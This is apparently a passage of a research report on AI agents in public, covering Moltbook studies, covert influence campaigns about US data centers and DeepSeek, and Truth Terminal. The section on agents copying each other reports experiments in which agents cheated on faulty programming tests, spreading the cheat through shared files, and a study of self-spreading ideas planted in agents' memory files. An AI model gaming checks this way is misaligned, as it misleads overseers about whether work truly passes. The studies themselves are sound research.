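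The 26 authors may be fewer than 26 people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all with one agent each, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the 17,000 owners that Wiz found in the database. Of the X accounts, 98.8% had the default profile picture, and the median number of followers was zero, as one would expect if people had opened spare accounts to claim extra agents.

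The coding itself is shaky. Cha and Kim had a second model, Claude Sonnet, recode 100 posts, half of which Qwen had marked as strong claims. The two agreed on 68% of the 97 posts that both coded. Given how often each used the label, they would have agreed on about 49% by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds luck, on a scale where 0 is luck and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.68 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.37

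Sonnet confirmed only 19 of Qwen's 50 strong claims and added none. If that proportion held for all 78 claims, about 30 would remain, and the rate among ordinary posts would fall to about 1%. No human coded any of the posts. Both models were presumably trained on a lot of writing about AI safety, which might lead them to find group identity where a human reader would not.

Moltbook's users showed no special interest in these claims. Posts about news drew 27% to 60% more comments than ordinary posts, but including a strong identity claim did not increase comments further. The enthusiasm for agents talking about AI came from people on X.

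### Comments that nobody answers

In the first days, almost every post on Moltbook got a comment, usually within half a minute, but Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. More than a third of messages (34.1%) were exact copies of another message, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. One template, which appeared 2,050 times, included the words "the president has arrived!" and advertised a memecoin.

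Agents in the larger sample also appear to have interacted little. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts got no comments. Where there were comments, 85.6% of threads consisted only of direct replies to the post, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. Of the pairs in which one agent replied to the other, only 3.3% had replies in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% in the studies of human platforms that the paper cites.

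Zerhoudi and colleagues also ran a classifier, trained on debates and social media, to check whether comments supported, contradicted or rephrased what they replied to. It found no argumentative link in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2% and disagreement in 0.01%. The near absence of disagreement is more striking than the 64.6%, because a comment can respond to a post without arguing. Jokes, thank-yous and simple questions would plausibly be classified as having no link, and it isn't clear how many Reddit comments the same classifier would put in that group.

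Their measure of shared vocabulary calls for even more caution. They report that comments share about 3% of their words with the post, but the measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined. A comment made of 20 different words, all taken from a post with 150 different words, would score only 13%.

Spam also affects all these averages. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that bots had flooded 33,578 threads, less than 1% of posts, with about 10 million comments, half of all those they had stored. Only 1.1% of comments are flagged as spam in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so some of their figures may describe crude scripts more than agents reading a feed.

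*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit from 2008, when Reddit had only just let users create their own communities. Reddit had more back-and-forth and longer chains of replies, while Moltbook's exchanges mostly went one way. The paper's counts work out to 41% of active Reddit users commenting at least once, compared with 25% of active Moltbook accounts. So Moltbook's thin conversation isn't just a result of the forum being new.

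### Agents that don't change

Agents might learn from what they read even when they don't reply. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this on about 290,000 posts by nearly 39,000 authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. (The timing test was by a different Li.) They converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings, so they could measure whether an agent's writing changed in meaning.

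One test checked whether votes influenced what agents posted. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, separated the three with the highest scores from the three with the lowest, and checked whether the next ten posts moved toward the high-scoring ones. They did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Another test compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on something with its 20 posts after. On average, the later posts were no closer to the text it had commented on than the earlier ones. The researchers ran the same comparison with random posts from the same day and got much the same result.

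Li, Li and Zhou conclude that what an agent writes depends on its model or its initial prompt and hardly at all on the other agents it interacts with. The vote test is weak evidence for this, because an agent can adapt to a score only if it fetches that score into its prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that more than half of posts got no upvotes, so many agents had no feedback. The comment test is better evidence, because an agent that writes a real answer to a post must have had that post in its prompt.

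A later and larger study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), reached the same conclusion about individual agents. It examined 42 communities over 18 weeks and found that their vocabularies grew apart, but the agents that stayed longest didn't change how they wrote. Newcomers' first posts already suited the community they had joined, and agents whose posts fitted in stayed active longer. A community could therefore acquire a recognizable style without any member picking it up from the others. This doesn't contradict Di Ciocco and colleagues, who found Moltbook's communities less distinct than Reddit's, since Moltbook's communities can grow apart and still be more alike than Reddit's.

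OpenClaw agents have memory files where they could note down a phrase or an opinion for their next visit, but apparently few did so in a way that showed up in their posts. This would be unsurprising if the agents lacked long-term memory, as Li, Han and colleagues say they do.

### Why the totals still look human

De Marzo and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion from the largest dataset, which has 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 6, 2026. They looked for statistical regularities known from human forums and found most of them. A few posts get enormous numbers of comments, while most get hardly any. Interest in a post fades at close to the rate seen on Twitter, so a post ten hours old gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old.

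Their own results differ from the human pattern in some ways. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. On Moltbook, they grow with comments to the power of 0.79, so a thread with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. In Moltbook discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies is also typically three, however many comments there are.

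Both sets of findings can be right because they describe different things. The human-like curves describe how attention spreads over posts, and a ranked feed can produce them without any conversation. If agents comment on whatever appears near the top, and comments and votes help keep a post there, a post with an early lead gets more exposure and so more comments, until a few threads are huge. New posts push old ones down, and interest in the old ones fades. None of this requires an agent to care what a post says or to remember who wrote it. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data fit this account, since a post's upvotes were almost uncorrelated with its length (0.06) but moderately correlated with its number of comments (0.32).

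Further support comes from a small public wiki that was not designed as a forum. In June 2026 thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit it from inside their test environments, and they used it to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterward. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reproduced most of the group patterns, including the very uneven crowding of agents onto pages. Their models were simple, with each agent copying whatever the page showed. Heavy-tailed curves are therefore poor evidence that a population of agents has relationships or shared beliefs. Holtz makes the same point about the short chains of connection between Moltbook accounts, which also occur in non-social networks.

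The totals also don't show how much of the activity took place around the launch. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day.

### Replaying science fiction and forum talk

A common explanation for the posts about consciousness and rebellion is that the agents are replaying their training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of stories about machines that wake up and many forum threads speculating about the idea. A model placed on a forum and told that it is an AI among AIs is therefore likely to write about its inner life. Fortune gave the same explanation for the agents' talk of secret channels.

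Astral Codex Ten discusses a broader version, the pseudonymous writer Janus's simulator theory that everything a model does is role-play, even answering ordinary questions. The blog adds that this matters less than it seems, because a model that role-plays a programmer well enough produces working software. Similarly, calling a post role-play may be a good answer to someone who takes it as evidence of an inner life, but the post can still do harm if other agents act on it.

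The explanation is plausible, but it risks being impossible to refute, because human writing contains nearly everything and almost any post resembles something in the training data. To be useful, it has to make a prediction, and the obvious one is that agents would write these posts whether or not they had read anyone else's. A researcher could test this by giving copies of one agent the same model and files, showing some of them Moltbook's feed and others an empty one, and comparing what they write. If the identity talk appeared only in the copies that read the feed, training data would be at most a partial explanation. The explanation would also be weaker if an expression coined on Moltbook, which no model could have learned in training, spread from account to account and stayed in use.

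Moltbook's instruction file uses wording similar to "my human", so agents may not have learned the phrase from one another, although Holtz treats it as a norm that emerged on the platform. More generally, the prompt is a serious alternative to training data as an explanation for what agents say, since OpenClaw's default personality file describes the agent as "becoming someone".

Cha and Kim's results also count against a simple version of the theory, in which training data alone leads agents to make group identity claims. If it did, most agents would make such claims occasionally, but 201 of the 227 authors made none in the sample. Agents may learn these claims from training, but something else, such as the persona, the owner or the choice of subject, seems to determine which accounts make them.

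Chirper.ai, an older agent-only site that resembles X, gives some idea of how much the persona matters. It opened in April 2023, and *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) counted more than 45,000 accounts there within months. A person writes a short description of a character and then watches while the platform's own software, which at first used ChatGPT, runs the agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes how the software repeatedly prompts each agent to pick an action from a list, such as posting, searching, replying or following someone. The owner's role in what an agent posts is therefore much clearer than on Moltbook, where anyone with an agent's key can post by hand.

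Chirper.ai's agents also posted far more than Moltbook's. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered more than 140 million posts by about 70,000 agents over one year, or about 2,000 each. Moltbook's active agents averaged about 23 posts in eight months. As in human networks, a few accounts on Chirper.ai had a large share of the follower connections. Attention on Moltbook is similarly concentrated.

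However, the same study describes more ordinary subjects, with everyday chatter and posts about hobbies, entertainment, politics and gaming, alongside science and philosophy. The models behind those agents had also been trained on plenty of science fiction. The comparison is loose, because the models were three years older and the site worked differently. But it suggests that a model given a character with hobbies will write about hobbies, and that Moltbook's agents wrote about being AI partly because their files and the site repeatedly identified them as AI.

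### Where agents do copy each other

Experiments published in November 2026 seem to contradict the view that nobody can influence agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

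Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier code and marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open ones. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

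The label was only part of the cause. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat worked much better, cutting cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, although it helped less once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

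Several differences could explain why Vaid's agents influenced each other strongly while agents on Moltbook barely do. Vaid's agents were stuck on a problem and could see how to solve it from a teammate's code, whereas an agent on Moltbook gains nothing by adopting another account's opinion about consciousness. Vaid's agents could also tell from the label "accepted" what would pass, but 97.3% of comments on Moltbook receive no upvotes.

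Timing probably matters most. Vaid measured what an agent did while the cheat was still in its prompt, whereas the Moltbook studies measured posts written over the following hours or days, when the text an agent had read was usually gone from the prompt. One of Vaid's experiments comes close to that situation. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

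The two kinds of study also measure different behavior. Cheating on a test is a single act that a program can detect, while Li, Li and Zhou looked for a shift in the average meaning of 20 posts. An agent could copy a phrase or join a scheme once without noticeably changing that average. Some of the duplicated messages that Holtz counted may come from agents copying each other, though scripts pasting advertisements would also produce duplicates.

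A difference between models is a less convincing explanation. Claude was the model that resisted in Vaid's tests, and 89% of the Moltbook agents that named a model in their profile named Claude. But only 1.5% of agents named one, and they were running versions from early 2026. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

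If the passing of time protects Moltbook's agents, their memory files are a weak point. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted self-spreading ideas in one agent's instructions and watched it persuade others through ordinary messages. The persuaded agents wrote the ideas into files, so the ideas outlasted the conversation that introduced them. The ideas did not spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about such ideas.

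## Covert campaigns about US data centers and DeepSeek

People clearly ran the covert campaigns of 2025 and 2026, whereas on Moltbook it was often unclear whether a person had any part in a post. The people behind the campaigns hid from readers who they were and how few of them there were. Staff in some campaigns used language models to write posts, but nothing published about them points to agents posting on their own timers.

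### Comics about power bills

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on June 10, describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) OpenAI called the first group's campaign "Data Center Bandwagon." Its users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They asked for short comments and comic strips in English that sounded like Americans from various backgrounds. The message was that AI data centers drive up demand for electricity and ordinary families pay for it.

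In one request, the users started from a regional newspaper's report on a power grid operator's auction and asked ChatGPT for a comic strip about the auction's prices, with comments blaming data centers for the rise. They also had ChatGPT add captions that made stock images of the electricity market seem to show the public subsidizing AI. Accounts on X with false identities then posted the results next to links to real news stories.

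OpenAI believes the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. Its evidence came from internal work reports that the team had ChatGPT edit. The reports described how the team planned to build believable, lasting accounts and how it had studied Facebook's recommendations and enforcement. Such material can give an AI provider unusually good evidence about whom a post serves, since a social platform sees only the finished posts and the accounts behind them. However, the company's government clients do not prove that a government ordered the campaign, and CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that OpenAI did not directly attribute it to the Chinese government.

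The same team also targeted Chinese critics of Beijing who live abroad. It asked the model for insults about Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. In another effort, the team posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and drafted messages to a YouTuber urging a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy.

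OpenAI described the data-center campaign as "small scale" and brief, with little or no genuine engagement on most posts, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026). Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, said it ran from roughly late 2025 through early 2026.

### "Tech and Tariffs"

The second group of accounts produced cartoons and comments that portrayed American tariffs and technology policy as a bid for world dominance. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. Other prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

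Some of the X accounts that posted this material had ties to other accounts that complained, from late 2025, that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI calls the complaints entirely false. None of the complaining accounts appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no prompts to examine and linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" by their behavior. One set of accounts reposted the other, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted that post and judged them all inauthentic. This is reasonable evidence of a single network, but it doesn't identify the people running it.

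OpenAI suggests a motive by pointing to rare earths, a market China dominates. In 2022 a pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company, over a processing plant planned for Texas, and it later attacked two North American firms. China's five-year plan had named rare-earth materials as a priority, and its recommendations for the next plan named AI as one. The parallel makes it plausible that someone in Beijing would want to damage OpenAI's reputation, but it is circumstantial because the plan covers so much of the economy that many targets would fit.

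### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. He explains it in a collection of essays on investigating influence operations by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). Investigators place an operation in one of six categories based on how many platforms carry its material and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers.

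| Category | How far the material gets | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 sites, usually to no response |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places picked it up |
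| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Russian trolls |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade papers that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It affects policy, diplomacy or events, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that a covert Indian operation had staged |

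Nimmo built the scale to compare operations while investigators are still uncovering them, so it measures potential impact. People must see a post for it to have any effect, but they may still ignore it.

Press accounts disagree about how OpenAI rated the data-center campaign. OpenAI's report rates only "Tech and Tariffs", which it puts in Category One because the activity stayed on one platform and didn't reach a wider audience. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* says the data-center campaign was rated Category One, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* applies that rating to the whole report. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns 1 and 2.

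CyberScoop's version fits Nimmo's definitions better. OpenAI writes that the data-center team posted on multiple platforms, and Business Insider names Facebook as well as X. An operation that uses two platforms but stays within its own circle of accounts belongs in Category Two. Category One is right if one counts only the posts about electricity, which OpenAI documents on X alone. The difference matters little here, because an operator can move from One to Two by opening accounts on a second site, without gaining any readers.

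The scale is also poorly suited to the other half of the campaign, the insults directed at dissidents. Unlike a comic about power bills, an insult can succeed even if only one person reads it. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, Tang (2026) reports similar comments to the Associated Press by Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub. Linvill sees no chance that Spamouflage could sway a real political conversation, because it is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". He considers it more effective at suppressing speech by harassing Chinese people abroad.

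*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites an April 2025 report from Anthropic about a service, already disrupted, that had used Anthropic's Claude models to run false personas for clients. The personas were meant to build relationships and settle into communities, so they would rate low on a scale designed around viral moments even if they succeeded.

### Ninety posts in January

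X announced on August 27, 2026 that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and that 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing.

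Clemson keeps data from suspended X accounts, and Linvill searched it for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January, and that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thinks X probably suspended them before they could gain followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider. Zero engagement means only that nobody responded, so a few people may have seen the posts. But an account with no followers, posting under a hashtag that nobody else uses, has few ways to reach anyone. X's announcement about the accounts, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

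OpenAI had listed #capacityauction among the Data Center Bandwagon hashtags in June. The cartoons, the argument and the dates also match, so X and OpenAI were probably describing some of the same posts. If there was only one campaign, X's announcement added little evidence that Chinese interference was widespread, although TechRadar took OpenAI's earlier report as a sign that X's case was not isolated.

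### Were the posts right about electricity?

The auction in the comics was real. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, holds capacity auctions in which power plants compete to be paid for promising to be available in a future year. Utilities pass the cost on to customers. Stan reports that the 2027/2028 auction ended at the maximum allowed price, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and still fell short of PJM's reliability target.

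That price comes to about $122 a year for each kilowatt of demand. For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts when the grid is at its peak, the share would be about $365 a year, or $30 a month. Not all of this is due to data centers, because the grid would need standby plants even without them. But when supply is short, large new customers push up the price for everyone, as the comments described.

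A TechSpot article critical of OpenAI's report cites a Bloomberg finding that electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near data centers. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the typical area. A price map alone also can't prove what caused a rise, since power lines, fuel and weather affect prices too. Still, the campaign's main claim had real support, and a reader who followed the links would have reached honest reporting.

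The accounts misrepresented who was complaining. A reader who saw a supposed American mother and a supposed American clerk both upset about their bills would have got a false idea of how many households were angry, but a largely sound idea of why they might be. Deleting the accounts corrects the impression of how many households were angry but doesn't affect the reasons they might be.

### Polls on data centers

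Published figures for Americans' opposition to data centers differ by more than a factor of two. In June 2026, Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cited a recent Harvard/MIT poll in which 32% opposed data centers in their area and 40% supported them. The same month, TechSpot cited a week-old report that 71% opposed data centers being built near their homes, up from 42% nine months earlier. SlashGear mentions a Gallup poll in which more people opposed a data center near them than opposed a nuclear plant.

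Wording probably explains part of the gap. "In your area" could mean anywhere in the county, while "near your home" suggests somewhere much closer. In the Harvard/MIT poll, 28% took neither side, and a question that pressed people to choose would push some of them into opposition. But even if all 28% had joined the opponents, the total would be 60%, still well below 71%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in timing, sampling or the questions themselves. Neither number alone shows what Americans think of data centers, since the answer depends partly on which poll is quoted.

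The covert campaign took place during the rise from 42% to 71%, which covers roughly September 2025 to June 2026, but it can't plausibly account for the opposition. If the two surveys are comparable, that 29-point rise represents about 75 million adults, while Linvill found 90 posts to which nobody responded. Opposition already included nearly a third of the country on the lowest of these poll figures. The polls don't prove that the campaign changed no minds, because they couldn't detect an effect on a few hundred people.

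### Who gains from a foreign culprit

OpenAI needs data centers and has sought money to build them, so a report that connects critics of data centers with Beijing is convenient for the company. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI is not a neutral party. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* described the temptation to attribute the opposition to a hostile power's misinformation, which would let developers present continued building as a patriotic duty.

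Politicians were already making the accusation before OpenAI published. In early June, Republican members of Congress asked the FBI director and two presidential science advisers to investigate foreign campaigns against American AI. Their letter relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-leaning groups funded by an American entrepreneur. It also cited Power the Future, an advocacy group for the energy industry. The investor Kevin O'Leary had suggested that some critics of his planned data center in Utah had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Two political strategists he named strongly disputed this. After wider protests, he agreed to halve the project.

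The letter predates OpenAI's report, so it can't have drawn on it. PC Gamer predicted that the report would feed the story of foreign interference whatever its conclusions, and some headlines support that prediction. One example is Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), although OpenAI had found no evidence that the accounts fueled any pushback.

Nimmo had tried to prevent this reading. "The debate existed already," he told reporters. He said a Chinese operation had tried to interfere in it, but his team saw no signs of success. He called the views on both sides reasonable and sincerely held. In its report, OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says the posts exploited existing concerns. A company intent on discrediting its opponents could easily have written something worse, and OpenAI had to admit that propagandists had used its own product.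 Linvill, who has no stake in building data centers, found that the posts had an even smaller audience than OpenAI's wording might suggest.

All of that supports the report's facts, but OpenAI's interest shows more clearly in what it chose to explain. It says the posts were "claiming" that data centers raise household costs without telling readers how far this is true, yet it calls the rumor about stolen ChatGPT data "entirely false". It also describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A reader who accepts every finding could still think the electricity argument was part of the deception.

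### Chinese accounts promote DeepSeek

A year earlier, accounts tied to the Chinese state had promoted a new language model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, after the model's release on January 20, 2025. Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, found that state, state-linked and pro-China actors spread the message that the model's low cost and strong performance threatened American dominance. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, told the *New York Times* that China could "quickly mobilize a range of actors" to spread such stories.

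The number of accounts that took part is unknown because Graphika's public statement doesn't give one. Not all of them were covert, since they included Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media, according to Table.Media's *Social media* (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which monitors such official accounts, recorded state media calling DeepSeek the "Sputnik moment for AI" and repeating praise for it, including from Trump. The same accounts ignored OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly used its data.

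An embassy that praises a Chinese company under its own name isn't spreading an inauthentic narrative, because readers know who is speaking and can discount the praise as they would an advertisement. Many embassies posting the same thing in the same week are coordinated, but that is normal for embassies. The finding concerns deception only where state-linked and pro-China accounts hid their connections, and Graphika didn't separate those accounts from the rest in its statement.

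Cyabra, a company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between January 21 and February 4 and classified 3,388 of them, or about 8%, as fake. On X the share was 15%, which Cyabra says is double the usual rate. It describes the fakes as one coordinated network whose tactics suggest that the Chinese government may have been involved.

Several details weaken that description. Cyabra says the 44.7% of fake profiles created in 2024 match DeepSeek's launch, but the model came out in 2025, so those accounts already existed and could as easily have been general-purpose accounts for hire. The company also found other fake networks using the DeepSeek hashtag to sell crypto tokens and to promote a competitor. If the 3,388 profiles include those, they weren't a single network promoting DeepSeek. The figure of 2,158 posts appears in one place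 as the total and in another as the count for February 3 alone. The evidence for a Chinese source, such as reused photographs of Chinese women and frequent mentions of China, is what one might expect from almost any spam about a famous Chinese app.

DeepSeek's app had also topped the download charts, and its release had shaken the US stock market. As with the data centers, the campaign joined a discussion that was already widespread. Nobody has measured how much the fake accounts added to the excitement.

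### Fake accounts on Nvidia's side

Covert campaigns may also serve clients other than governments. In November 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies, published *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* on its news site, Model Republic. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The group identified more than 400 apparent fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that had posted thousands of times since November 2025, generally taking Nvidia's side. They opposed limits on selling AI chips to China, insulted members of Congress who favored such limits and dismissed worries about AI safety. Dozens had sent more than 100 replies to one former national security official who argues for export controls.

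Most of the accounts posed as ordinary Americans, including day traders and a nurse's aide. X lists about 80% of them as based in the United States, but warns that the location may be inaccurate for nearly all of those. The network also supported other causes, including one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that it was a business with several customers. The Midas Project traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed.

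It remains unknown who paid for the posts about chips. Nvidia told the group that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. Nvidia stood to gain, but that doesn't show it was the client, just as Beijing's interest in fewer American data centers doesn't show that it ordered the comics. Others profit from chip sales too, and a contractor might run a sample campaign to attract business. The finding also rests on a single investigation by a group that campaigns on AI policy. Still, it describes a longer and more persistent effort than the handful of posts in January that led to two corporate announcements and extensive news coverage.

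### What outsiders can check

Drawing on years of analyzing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, DiResta (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. A takedown report is good evidence of effort. It can establish that accounts existed, what they posted and, if the company has login records or prompts, that the same people probably ran them. Login records might make a platform confident that a network operated from China, but they may not reveal who ran it or whether the government directed it.

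Outsiders used to be able to test such conclusions. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes, but one had 31,303 engagements. With the full data, researchers can find both the rare post that reached people and the hundreds of thousands that didn't, whereas a company's selection of screenshots can make either kind look typical.

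Researchers can also use shared data to find things the platform didn't announce. In the collection by Jackson and colleagues, Jacob Wallis writes that his team at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute examined 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to China in 2019. Some had previously advertised Indonesian IT support, then switched at the same time to posting in Chinese about protests in Hong Kong. They posted during Beijing's working hours. The team hypothesized that someone acting for the government had bought the accounts from spammers.

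X's August announcement, which DiResta calls its first public takedown in years, came without a data set. Linvill could check it only because Clemson had kept its own copies and a hashtag was legible in a screenshot. OpenAI's central evidence is even harder to verify because the company describes the prompts and work reports that point to a Chinese contractor but doesn't reproduce them. Outsiders can partly confirm its judgment about the audience but have to trust its judgment about the operator. Privacy and the risk of teaching operators what gave them away are fair reasons to withhold some of this material. Vetted researchers could see it under confidentiality, as Twitter's vetted researchers once did before public release.

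OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT account, but it can't delete a post on X or stop the operator from moving to another model. OpenAI found it ironic that these teams had used an American product, because it had reported in February that China's strategy for such operations favors Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. Outsiders can't read the prompts sent to those models. Provider reports therefore cover only campaigns whose staff chose a monitored service and, in this case, gave it their own work reports to edit. A more careful team could have reached a larger audience, or none at all, without OpenAI having any record of its prompts.

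## Three agents with public personas: Truth Terminal, MJ Rathbun and Tom

Unlike the accounts in the data-center campaign, which passed for ordinary Americans, Truth Terminal, MJ Rathbun and Tom became famous as AI agents. People argued over how much their owners influenced what they posted. Truth Terminal was active among people on X, MJ Rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Tom on Wikipedia.

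### Truth Terminal and the GOAT coin

Truth Terminal came out of Infinite Backrooms, a project by the developer Andy Ayrey in which two AI models talked to each other endlessly. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* identifies them as two Claude 3 Opus models, whose ramblings became training material for Truth Terminal. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* describes the bot itself as running on Claude 3, perhaps confusing it with those models. On X, the bot promoted a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene shock meme from the early web.

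The bot was posting by June 2024. In mid-July Ayrey revealed that he had made it and that he chose which of the model's outputs to post. "There's no unsupervised posting yet," he wrote.

Choosing which drafts to post can make a model look much stranger than it is. Suppose one draft in twenty is startling, and someone reads twenty drafts before choosing each post. The chance that at least one of them is startling is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so that share of posts could be startling even though only 5% of drafts are. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many drafts Ayrey rejected.

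After an exchange with Truth Terminal, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. The bot also pitched him a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Users began "farming" interactions with the account, so it had an audience with a financial interest in it before any coin existed.

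In October the bot endorsed a new memecoin called GOAT, short for Goatseus Maximus. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". The coin's market value reached $150 million in less than four days amid rumors that the bot had launched it, ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Creator* (2024) reported. On October 13 Ayrey said the bot had helped promote the coin but was not directly responsible for launching it. GOAT kept rising after his correction and was worth almost $880 million when it was two weeks old, according to Unchained.

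The bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency when the coin's market value was just under $300 million. A program can't legally own property, so whoever held the wallet's keys controlled that money. Ayrey said he was "not a crypto person at all" and described the project as research into how memes spread. Both statements may be true, but they concern his motives and don't show who profited.

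GOAT's buyers cared a lot about whether an AI was running the account. When a misspelled post made people doubt it, the token fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day, BeInCrypto reported. Ayrey explained that language models predict what comes next in a text, typos included, and the price recovered to $0.33. Other news may have moved the price too. The typo was weak evidence that a person wrote the post, since models trained on messy text do misspell words. Ayrey had also already said in July that a person was involved.

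A reader in October could therefore have known that a model wrote the posts and that Ayrey had at least recently been choosing them. It is less clear whether he still approved each one, because his July statement included the word "yet" and The Defiant described the bot as "largely independent" with operators behind it. A reader might also have mistaken the AI and its human maker for two separate supporters of the coin, when both belonged to one project. An endorsement of a joke coin contains little that can be checked as true or false, and the main false claim, that the bot had launched GOAT, came from rumors about the bot.

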